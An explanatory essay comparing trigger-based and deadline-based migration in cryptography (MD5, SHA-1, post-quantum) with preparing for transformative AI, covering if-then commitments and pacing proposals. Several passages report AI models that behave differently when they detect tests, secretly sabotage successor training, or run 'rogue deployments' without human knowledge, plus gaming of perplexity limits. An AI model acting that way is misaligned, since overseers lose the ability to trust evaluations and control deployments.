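If an organisation waits for a sign of danger and its migration time *R* is longer than the warning time *W*, an attacker can forge its signatures for a period of *R* − *W*. With two years' warning and a five-year migration, that is 5 − 2 = 3 years. If the migration takes one year, the organisation finishes a year before the danger arrives, so waiting is safe for signatures.

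The response time includes noticing the sign, deciding that it is genuine and approving the money, as well as the engineering. If the steps before the engineering take nine months, a one-year migration ends 21 months after the sign, and most of the spare year has gone.

The warning time is as uncertain as the arrival date. If the first cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is kept secret, defenders will have no warning time, because the first sign they see may be a forged software update. Waiting for a sign of danger therefore suits dangers that develop in public, but the builders of a code-breaking machine have good reasons to hide it.

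### Making the response faster

Nobody can do much about *W*, but an organisation can reduce *R* through crypto-agility. The main American guide is NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025). PQShield's *NIST finalizes Cybersecurity Whitepaper 39* highlights four of its techniques. Programmers keep the cryptography in a separate module, have applications request "a secure connection" instead of a named algorithm, store the list of permitted algorithms in a settings file, and support hybrids during the transition.

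Suppose a hospital has RSA written into 50 programs. To replace it, engineers have to edit and retest all 50. If the programs instead use a shared library for secure connections, the engineers can update the library, change the settings file and spend most of their time on testing. The organisations the hospital connects to still have to accept the new method, so its ability to switch also depends on them.

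Hardware is another limit. A device checks its software against a *root of trust*, a key or piece of code built in at the factory that the owner may be unable to change. A controller with room for a 64-byte signature may not have room for a 2,420-byte ML-DSA signature, however well its programmers organised the code. NSA (2026) advises buyers to look for spare processing power and memory as well as replaceable algorithms.

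Supporting several methods may also let an attacker trick two computers into choosing the weakest one they share. In 2015 researchers published two attacks of this kind, FREAK and Logjam, which made browsers and servers fall back on deliberately weak keys left over from American export rules of the 1990s. An agile system therefore has to make it easy to remove old methods as well as add new ones.

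An organisation that claims it could migrate in a year should test the claim by migrating one service and timing the work. Otherwise its estimate of *R* is a guess, and Y2K managers' guesses about their own programs were mostly too optimistic.

### Why triggers fail for recorded secrets

Agility cannot rescue a message that an eavesdropper has already copied. If data must stay secret for *x* years, waiting for a sign is safe only if

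*W* ≥ *x* + *R*.

This is Mosca's inequality with time measured from the sign. If the organisation's secrets must be kept for ten years and its migration takes one year, it would need 11 years' warning. If it gets only two years, the attacker can read, while it is still sensitive, everything recorded from eight years before the sign until one year after it. Even an instant migration would protect only the data from the last of those nine years.

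The trigger would have to come so early that it would hardly be a sign of danger. Shor's discovery in 1994 arguably came early enough, but the replacements were not ready. Now that standards exist, the sensible rule for key establishment is to migrate as soon as the work can be done well. There is a real choice between a date and a trigger only for signatures and for data that soon stops being sensitive.

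### MD5 and the forged certificate

Cryptographers have seen a sign of danger tested as a trigger for action in the case of hash functions. Signature systems use these functions to shorten a message before signing it. If two documents have the same hash, called a *collision*, a signature on one is also valid for the other. An attacker who finds a collision between a harmless document and a harmful one can ask for a signature on the first and attach it to the second.

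MD5, published in 1992, was one of the most widely used hash functions. In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its main component and advised against using MD5 in new designs that needed collision resistance. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented collisions in the full function at one of the field's largest conferences.

Four years later, some certificate authorities were still signing with MD5. Seven researchers collected about 30,000 website certificates and found about 9,000 that used MD5, nearly all from one brand, RapidSSL. They set out to obtain an ordinary certificate with the same hash as a second certificate that would let its holder issue certificates for any website. To prepare the match, they had to predict the serial number and time RapidSSL would put on the ordinary certificate. The serial numbers ran in sequence, and the system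 issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the request. The researchers did the calculations on a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

The team presented the forged certificate in Berlin on 30 December 2008. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped signing with MD5 within hours. It had already planned to stop by the end of January, so the demonstration brought the date forward by about a month.

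The warning-time condition had been met easily. *W* was more than four years, and the part of *R* that VeriSign controlled turned out to be less than a day. MD5 still stayed in use long enough for somebody to forge a certificate, because nobody was required to act on the 2004 warning sign. The internet's main standards body did not formally declare MD5 unacceptable for signatures until March 2011.

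By then attackers were probably using a forgery of their own. In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers mostly in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate, dated February 2010, which let them disguise Flame as a Windows update. In 2005 Microsoft had told its programmers to stop using MD5 in new code, but a licensing service that few people thought about was still signing certificates with it.

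Marc Stevens, one of the seven researchers of 2008, analysed the forgery and found that Flame's makers had used a collision attack unlike any in the published literature, based on their own secret research. Defenders who were waiting for a public sign of misuse saw one about two years after the date on the forged certificate.

### What ended the use of SHA-1

SHA-1 was the usual replacement for MD5. In February 2005 Wang and two colleagues announced an attack that would find a collision in about 2⁶⁹ steps, instead of the 2⁸⁰ needed for a brute-force search. The attack was about 2,000 times faster but still required too much computation to carry out.

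NIST had already planned to phase out SHA-1 by 2010. In 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. In January 2011 it extended the deadline to the end of 2013. In early 2014 more than 90% of website certificates still used SHA-1, including a new one for NIST's own website.

Browser makers then set their own dates. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would stop trusting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017. In September 2014 Google said that Chrome would show increasingly serious warnings on sites whose SHA-1 certificates were valid into 2017. By October 2016 the share of Firefox's secure connections that relied on public SHA-1 certificates had fallen to 0.8%. Chrome dropped support for them in January 2017.

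On 23 February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first SHA-1 collision, two PDF files with the same hash. Producing it took about 9.2 quintillion hash calculations. Very few websites were still exposed when it was published.

| Pressure | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A theoretical attack | February 2005 | Little change in certificates |
| NIST's deadlines | End of 2010, later end of 2013 | More than 90% of certificates still used SHA-1 in early 2014 |
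| Browser makers' deadlines and warnings | Announced in 2013 and 2014 | 0.8% of Firefox connections by October 2016 |
| A public collision | February 2017 | Stragglers outside the web began to react |

Browser makers got website owners to act because they could frighten away a site's visitors, whereas NIST had no power over private companies. The browser makers deserve slightly less credit than this comparison suggests, because owners had to replace expiring certificates every few years anyway and attacks were getting cheaper. The signs of danger also mattered, since the browser makers, a few companies with power over everyone else, set their dates because of the published research.

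A sign of danger also helped keep the deadline from being extended. In 2015 the security company Symantec proposed letting certificate authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year. That October, Stevens and two colleagues broke the main component of SHA-1 and estimated that a full collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. Symantec withdrew the proposal.

The dates did cause some problems. When Firefox began rejecting new SHA-1 certificates in January 2016, people whose antivirus software or office network inspected their traffic lost access to secure websites, and Mozilla had to reverse the change temporarily. In February it let Symantec issue a few more SHA-1 certificates for Worldpay, a payments company with about 10,000 terminals that couldn't use anything newer.

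Browser makers could not push developers outside the web to replace SHA-1. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code, identifies files by their SHA-1 hashes. Its developers added a detector for known collision attacks within three months of the 2017 result, but moving to a new hash function has taken them many years. NIST's final date for SHA-1 in federal systems is now the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's attack.

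### A public alarm for quantum computers

Someone may build a CRQC in secret, so some people have proposed ways to reveal its arrival. In 2018 the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake suggested "cryptographic canaries", public puzzles with a reward for solving them. A solution would prove that the underlying cryptographic method was failing, and could automatically trigger a system's switch to a backup.

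Bitcoin developers have discussed a version that uses an ordinary-looking address. Normally the owner picks a private key and computes the public key from it. For the canary, anyone can derive a public key from the hash of a well-known phrase, so nobody knows the private key. If coins leave that address, somebody has broken Bitcoin's elliptic-curve cryptography. The network could then refuse old-style signatures, or accept them only with extra proof of ownership, without a committee having to judge whether the alarm was genuine. The canary would work equally well if the attacker used an ordinary computer.

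A canary with a full-sized key dies at the same moment as everyone else's keys, so *W* is zero at best. A smaller key should fall earlier, but it has to be large enough that ordinary computers can't break it. A 160-bit curve would take an ordinary computer about 2⁸⁰ steps, which is enough. A quantum attack needs logical qubits roughly in proportion to the length of the key, so the small curve needs about

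160 ÷ 256 = 62.5%

of the machine that breaks Bitcoin's curve. If the largest machines doubled in size every year, they would cover the remaining distance in about eight months. A 120-bit curve would give about 13 months, but a well-funded group with ordinary computers might be able to set it off.

Eight months is too short for Bitcoin. Chaincode Labs, which funds Bitcoin research, estimated in a 2025 report that emergency measures would take about two years and a full migration about seven. Jameson Lopp and several other developers have proposed acting on a date instead. The network would reject the old type of signature about five years after adopting quantum-resistant addresses. The proposal has a serious drawback, because it would freeze the coins of anyone who missed the date.

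The thief also has little reason to take the canary's reward, because quietly taking coins from old addresses with visible keys would pay far more than volunteers could raise. A government reading its rivals' messages would not take the money. An unclaimed reward is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though its theft would be very strong evidence of danger.

Measurements of hardware should give earlier warning. A government could adopt Gidney's test, about one failure in a trillion logical operations, as its signal to act. This would work only if laboratories kept publishing their results and someone checked them.

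### The first week of December 2026

Governments and companies got a sign of danger in December 2026, and most of the people it concerned could not tell what it meant.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that rumours were already circulating that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published its lattice papers. On Wednesday, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name them.

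The same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices issued a calmer statement, in which they judged that the advances did not "present an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies endorsed the government's advice in a two-sentence statement. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, said he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA and called it "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

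People who knew more could not explain what they knew. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that organisations should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Cloudflare sells protection against this danger, but it had also switched on post-quantum encryption for its customers years earlier.

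Others filled the gap with guesses. Elon Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure", but Segal (2026) points out in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the agencies had not said this. The price of bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. On Thursday, security experts told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

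The lattice papers concerned the new standards and had appeared two days before the advisory, so early reports mistakenly connected the two. Otto (2026) wrote in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's push followed Anthropic's disclosures about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If those disclosures had prompted the advisory, its advice would have made little sense, because the NSA would have been hurrying people towards the methods that had just come under attack.

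Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) clarified this on Thursday. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers, and concerned other algorithms now in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He also said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that people with automatic updates would receive the remaining protection without doing anything.

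On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. Anthropic wrote in the joint statement that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and so have existed as long as the methods have. The companies also confirmed that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. Officials spent the day trying to calm people, and one told Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained."

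*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), published on 6 December, added no technical detail. The two companies are withholding their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards on their models so that customers can't use the models to develop similar attacks.

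### What outsiders could infer

To apply the warning-time condition, an organisation needs to know which of its systems are affected and how long it has before someone can attack them. The public knows neither. "Weakness" could mean an attack that a government could run next month, or one that is a thousand times faster than earlier attacks but still too slow to use.

The companies know what the weaknesses are, and they set themselves a deadline of the first half of 2027, and an earlier one for critical systems. That suggests they don't expect attacks on ordinary systems within weeks, but consider several years too long to wait. This is only a rough clue, because the date may be the earliest they can manage, and both companies benefit from being seen as powerful and responsible.

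Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which is more worrying because a third team can probably do the same. The companies themselves point out that there are also laboratories outside the United States. Withholding the method delays others, but probably not for long.

Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle disclose more by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, as Babbush and colleagues did, that names the algorithm and the number of steps without revealing the method. Even the name would show a rival where to search, though, and a rival with capable AI models can search quickly. But if Valsorda guessed the target correctly from the NSA's advice, foreign intelligence services have presumably guessed it too, and silence about the target mainly hurts defenders who are trying to decide what to replace first.

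### Immediate to begin or immediate to finish

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that has campaigned for this migration, noticed that the NSA's headline about immediate action didn't match the instructions in the advisory. The NSA told operators to make an inventory, turn off weak options in TLS, set up new certificate authorities, reissue certificates, re-sign software and update firmware. Operators can change some settings at once, but the whole list takes months or years, and some steps have to wait for others. For example, an operator has to set up a new certificate authority before it can issue new certificates.

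In R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Dalton worries most that people will confuse "immediately begin" with "immediately finish". He expects outages if managers rush to install new algorithms on equipment that can't handle them, instead of first finding money and staff and starting the inventory. Agencies also have few products to choose from, since only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required certificate in September.

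He adds that an agency that needed this advisory to start its inventory had already ignored Executive Order 14412 and the instructions that followed it. Because the steps are the same as before, he thinks the alarm is useful mainly for getting managers' attention. That is a little too dismissive. If ordinary computers can attack some current signatures, agencies should replace those signatures sooner than planned, which changes the order of the work.

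The NCSC urged organisations to act but kept its published timetable. Whitehouse said that the dates "aren't optional" and that organisations could no longer excuse delay by arguing that quantum computers might never arrive. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the lattice papers had drawn similar advice two days earlier, which was to carry on with the existing timetable. An organisation already working towards a date could follow both pieces of advice without changing much, while one that had been waiting for a sign of danger now had to work out what the sign meant.

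### What each rule costs when it is wrong

Managers treat a mandated deadline that is too late as permission to wait. If the deadline is too early, organisations buy immature products, make mistakes in a hurry and may adopt a method that researchers later break. The NCSC (2024) warned in slides that "rushing migration will lead to bad cyber security outcomes", and wanted the timetable to depend on when well-made products became available. Jeremy Bradley, who led the work on the British timetable, said in the podcast episode *NCSC proposes its PQC transition timeline to UK Policy makers* that his team planned around the readiness of technology and organisations instead of waiting for a cryptographically relevant quantum computer.

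A trigger fails if the sign is secret, late or ignored. It can also go off by mistake. If a company had planned to abandon lattice methods as soon as a credible expert published a fast quantum attack on them, it would have started in April 2024, when Yilei Chen announced one. About a week later, readers found an error that invalidated the attack.

A rough calculation shows when waiting is worth the risk. Suppose migrating costs $10 million, each year of exposure to forged signatures costs $20 million, and a company that waits would be exposed for three years if the danger came. Let *q* be the chance that it ever comes. Waiting saves $10 million if it doesn't and loses $60 million if it does, so waiting is cheaper on average only if

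10(1 − *q*) > 60*q*,

or *q* < 1/7, about 14%. These figures are invented, and they favour the early starter by assuming that it finishes in time. If agility cuts the exposure to zero, waiting wins at any *q* below 100%, as long as the sign is public. The case for a trigger therefore depends less on the odds of a CRQC than on how fast the company can move and whether it will see the sign.

### A latest date that signs can bring forward

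An organisation can use both rules by setting a latest start date and agreeing in advance which signs will make it start sooner. Suppose a migration takes five years and, under the calendar rule, starts in January 2031 and finishes by January 2036. In the first two rows, the sign comes two years before the break. In the third, nobody sees a sign, so an organisation relying on a trigger starts when the first forgery is discovered.

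| What happens | Trigger only | Date only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in January 2028, break in January 2030 | 3 years exposed | 6 years exposed | 3 years exposed |
| Sign in January 2033, break in January 2035 | 3 years exposed | 1 year exposed | 1 year exposed |
| No sign, break in January 2035 | At least 5 years exposed | 1 year exposed | 1 year exposed |
| No break | Pays nothing | Pays for the migration | Pays for the migration |

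Under the combined rule, an organisation is never exposed for longer than under the better of the other two, but it loses the trigger's one advantage, which is saving the whole cost if the danger never comes. The exposure could be shorter than the table shows. By January 2033 the organisation in the second row has finished two years of work and has three left, so it would be ready for the break if it worked 1.5 times as fast from then on.

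Signs of danger should bring the deadline forward, but a lack of them should never delay it. A year without such signs is weak evidence of safety because a CRQC might be secret, and suppliers who expect an extension have a reason to wait for one. After NIST extended its SHA-1 deadline to 2013, almost nobody moved off SHA-1 for another year. Browser makers, however, kept their date after Symantec withdrew its request for an extension. Ounsworth also wanted a way to move deadlines earlier, and complained that NIST's 2024 draft gave the agency none.

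The exception is a sign that the replacement is failing. If someone found a practical attack on ML-KEM, a government that kept its date would be forcing people to install a broken method. It would have to change the method and then decide whether the date was still possible. A finished backup standard would make that decision much easier, but the planned backup, HQC, is not due until 2027.

Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on the signs. Hundreds of experts knew what the MD5 collisions of 2004 meant, but none of them had the authority to make RapidSSL stop using MD5. A government could name a body to judge the evidence, including evidence too sensitive to publish, and give it the power to announce a new date without explaining the attack. In December 2026 the NSA had the evidence and could have set such a date for national security systems, but its announcement gave only the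 word "immediately" instead of a date.

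## What the two cases suggest about preparing for transformative AI

People who worry about advanced AI sometimes cite Y2K as proof that the world can prepare in time. The most direct comparison is *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Its author, who works on software maintenance tools, had just watched a talk by Martyn Thomas. The author thought the world had coordinated successfully on Y2K but failed to do so against COVID-19, and hoped that controlling AI would turn out more like Y2K.

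The post suggests several reasons why Y2K went better. Specialists did most of the work. The bug did not adapt, so a bank did not face a new variant after its consultants left. The work had a definite end, and anyone could set a clock forward to see what would happen if they did nothing. One reader replied that being able to run this test must have been decisive. Another pointed out that companies had about three years and paid once for each system, whereas COVID required decisions within three weeks and precautions with no clear end. This reader thought acid rain and the ozone hole were closer parallels to Y2K, because companies also dealt with those through one-time investments spread over several years.

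Preparation for AI lacks most of these advantages, so the post is more useful as a list of what made Y2K easy than as a reason for optimism. Published comparisons between AI and post-quantum cryptography are harder to find, although post-quantum cryptography is the closer match because its deadline is unknown, it involves an adversary, and researchers had to invent the fix.

### Testing the analogy

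| | Y2K | Post-quantum cryptography | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers say exactly what a failure is? | Yes: a program misreads the year | Yes: an attacker recovers a key or forges a signature | Only for some dangers |
| Is there an agreed test of a fix? | Yes: set the clock forward | Partly: years of public attacks | No |
| Can people attack a fix before the danger exists? | Yes | Yes | Partly, on today's models |
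| Do those who prepare also build the threat? | No | A few, such as Google | Many do |
| Does a fix protect whoever installs it? | Mostly | Mostly | Only from their own models |

Some AI dangers are specific enough to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials that compare how well novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. Nobody has a comparable trial for a model that secretly sabotages the training of its successors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous.

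A payroll program behaves the same way whether the date is real or set by a tester, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test, and Anthropic expects models to get better at detecting them. The policy therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of setting them a pass mark, so someone has to judge the argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey on how people used the models, and METR criticised its sample size and question framing.

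NIST's contest showed how much outside attackers can contribute, and AI companies can use the same method for some safeguards. Anthropic, for example, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. An attack on ML-KEM today tests the same algorithm that would face a quantum computer in 2035, but nobody can yet test a safeguard on a model from 2035. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its analysis, sudden changes in capability as models grow.

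The largest difference is that AI companies can delay their deadline by slowing down, though they lose money if they do. Y2K teams could not postpone 2000, and a hospital that is late with its migration can't delay the quantum computer. Amodei (2026), who builds AI himself as the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

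One careful AI developer cannot protect everyone. Its safeguards make only its own models safer, and people can still misuse a rival's. By contrast, a hospital that replaces its encryption protects its own records even if other hospitals do nothing.

### Whether to wait

The economist Robin Hanson has long thought that most work on AI risk comes too early. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson, 2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expected AI to spread much as earlier technologies had, with many competing suppliers selling systems that improve gradually and people dealing with most problems as they appear. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a whole company or army could do more damage, but owners already face that danger from human managers, and Hanson thought liability insurance and the usual defences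 against coups would be enough.

He argued that people have usually learned to control a technology by seeing in detail how it works, and that money invested now will pay for more analysis later. He thought early effort would make sense if a few breakthroughs could suddenly put one AI far ahead of everything else, but he found that implausible given the history of innovation. He had already said in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that one should wait on most problems until they "show themselves in a substantial form", though he allowed for exceptions.

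Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no such moment would come. He thought a fire alarm works mainly because people know that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. In a 1960s experiment he cited, smoke seeped into a room. Three-quarters of the people who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky expected that no signal about AI would make it socially safe to act, so people who waited for one would never start.

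The history of MD5 partly supports Yudkowsky's argument, because certificate authorities kept using MD5 even after experts recognised the 2004 collisions as a warning. But a forged certificate did get VeriSign to act within hours, which shows that some signs work as alarms, although they may come too late.

Hanson wanted to wait for concrete detail before starting, and that condition now looks close to met. In 2022 he wrote that no machine-learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. That is still far from a coup, but it gives researchers such detail.

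Two papers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute treat the question as one of allocating effort over time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord agreed that early work is nearsighted, because people can't yet see the details of the problem. But he argued that some work benefits from starting early: setting a field's direction before it becomes hard to change, training researchers who will train others, and doing research in which each step depends on the last.

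Y2K repair tools improved so quickly that organisations able to use other people's tools benefited from waiting. Waiting would have been much worse for post-quantum cryptography, because NIST's contest depended on decades of earlier mathematics. But choosing a standard early would have been risky, since Rainbow and SIKE were broken late in the contest. For AI, this favours starting research and training researchers early, but not committing early to one safety method.

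Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) adds that work done now helps whenever the danger comes, while work done later helps only if it comes late. An invented example shows how this competes with Hanson's point about investing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in five years, after people have done 100 person-years of safety work, and an 80% chance that it arrives in twenty years, after 2,000. If each doubling of the total does the same amount of good, the value of one more person-year is proportional to 1 divided by the total. A person-year now is worth

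0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.8 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0024.

Someone who instead invests the money at 8% for ten years can then pay for 2.16 person-years, but these help only in the later scenario:

2.16 × 0.8 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.00086.

Early work is worth almost three times as much as later work if both are equally well aimed. Waiting is better if nearsightedness reduces the value of early work to less than about 36% of that. Hanson and Cotton-Barratt therefore disagree more about how much anyone can usefully do before seeing the problem clearly than about principle. The case for early work should be stronger in 2026 than it was in 2015, because researchers now have capable models to study.

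### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to prepare without knowing the date. A developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. (Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife.)

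This is a capability trigger, with the important addition that a developer can lengthen the warning time for its own models as much as it likes if it really stops at the threshold. Defenders can't lengthen the warning time before a quantum computer arrives. But if a rival is six months behind and does not stop, the pause gains only six months before someone else has the same capability.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the original approach as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

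Anthropic's version of July 2026 has these thresholds:

| What AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain its filters, access controls and security |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detecting the threat |
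| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them |
| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test the models' alignment, and publish the results for outside review |

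Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It aims to have outsiders review its reports, and since April 2026 the trust that oversees the company has had the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have become less strict. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The February 2026 rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises a company won't keep. That is fair, but an if-then commitment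 that depends on competitors gives the public much less assurance than Anthropic's original commitment did. OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated research several times (Anthropic 2026). In March 2025 it split the threshold into one for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026 it redefined the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, and in April it clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Some of these changes make the threshold clearer, but Anthropic has been making them while its models approach the threshold, whereas NIST fixed its security levels before cryptographers attacked the candidates.

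The company originally wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in scale away from the danger. In October 2024 it reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide this margin and that it could not predict such margins confidently. A sixfold margin would also give less time to respond if progress sped up, which is when that time would be needed. The current policy's example of normal progress is a ninefold yearly increase in effective scale, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If the pace doubled, effective scale would grow 81-fold in a year, and the margin would last about five months.

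### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through the filings for the company's planned share sale. In the first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that it had missed one in the past. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. The next day it wrote that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

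Acting on an expectation is sensible, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. But outsiders can hardly check an expectation, and even measurements would not let them settle the matter. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

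METR had more data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised as finding that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. The public had to trust the conclusion without seeing that evidence, as it did with the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026.

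An early trigger gains time only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. When this threshold was crossed, the company had no settled response. According to Zinner, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

### Measuring how close AI is

Companies could agree on a trigger more easily if they had a common measure of progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one based on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives the next piece of a text a probability of *p*, its loss on that piece is

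−log *p*.

Using natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. Researchers average the loss over a long text the model has not seen, and a lower average means better predictions. Perplexity expresses the same number in another way. Pachocki wanted developers to set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

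He also published OpenAI's figures, which are a reason to be cautious about forecasting from trends. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, nine months brings as much improvement as more than five years did before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of text was small.

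Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He too published his company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects some of the figures, with capability measured on a general index.

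| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies could also change a model's measured loss by changing how they train it or format the test. Kaplan worries that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another objection from Anthropic, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

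Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* how easy cheating could be. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry that unused methods could pile up under a limit, allowing a company that broke the agreement, or a thief, to catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a flawed limit could slow development and could be improved later.

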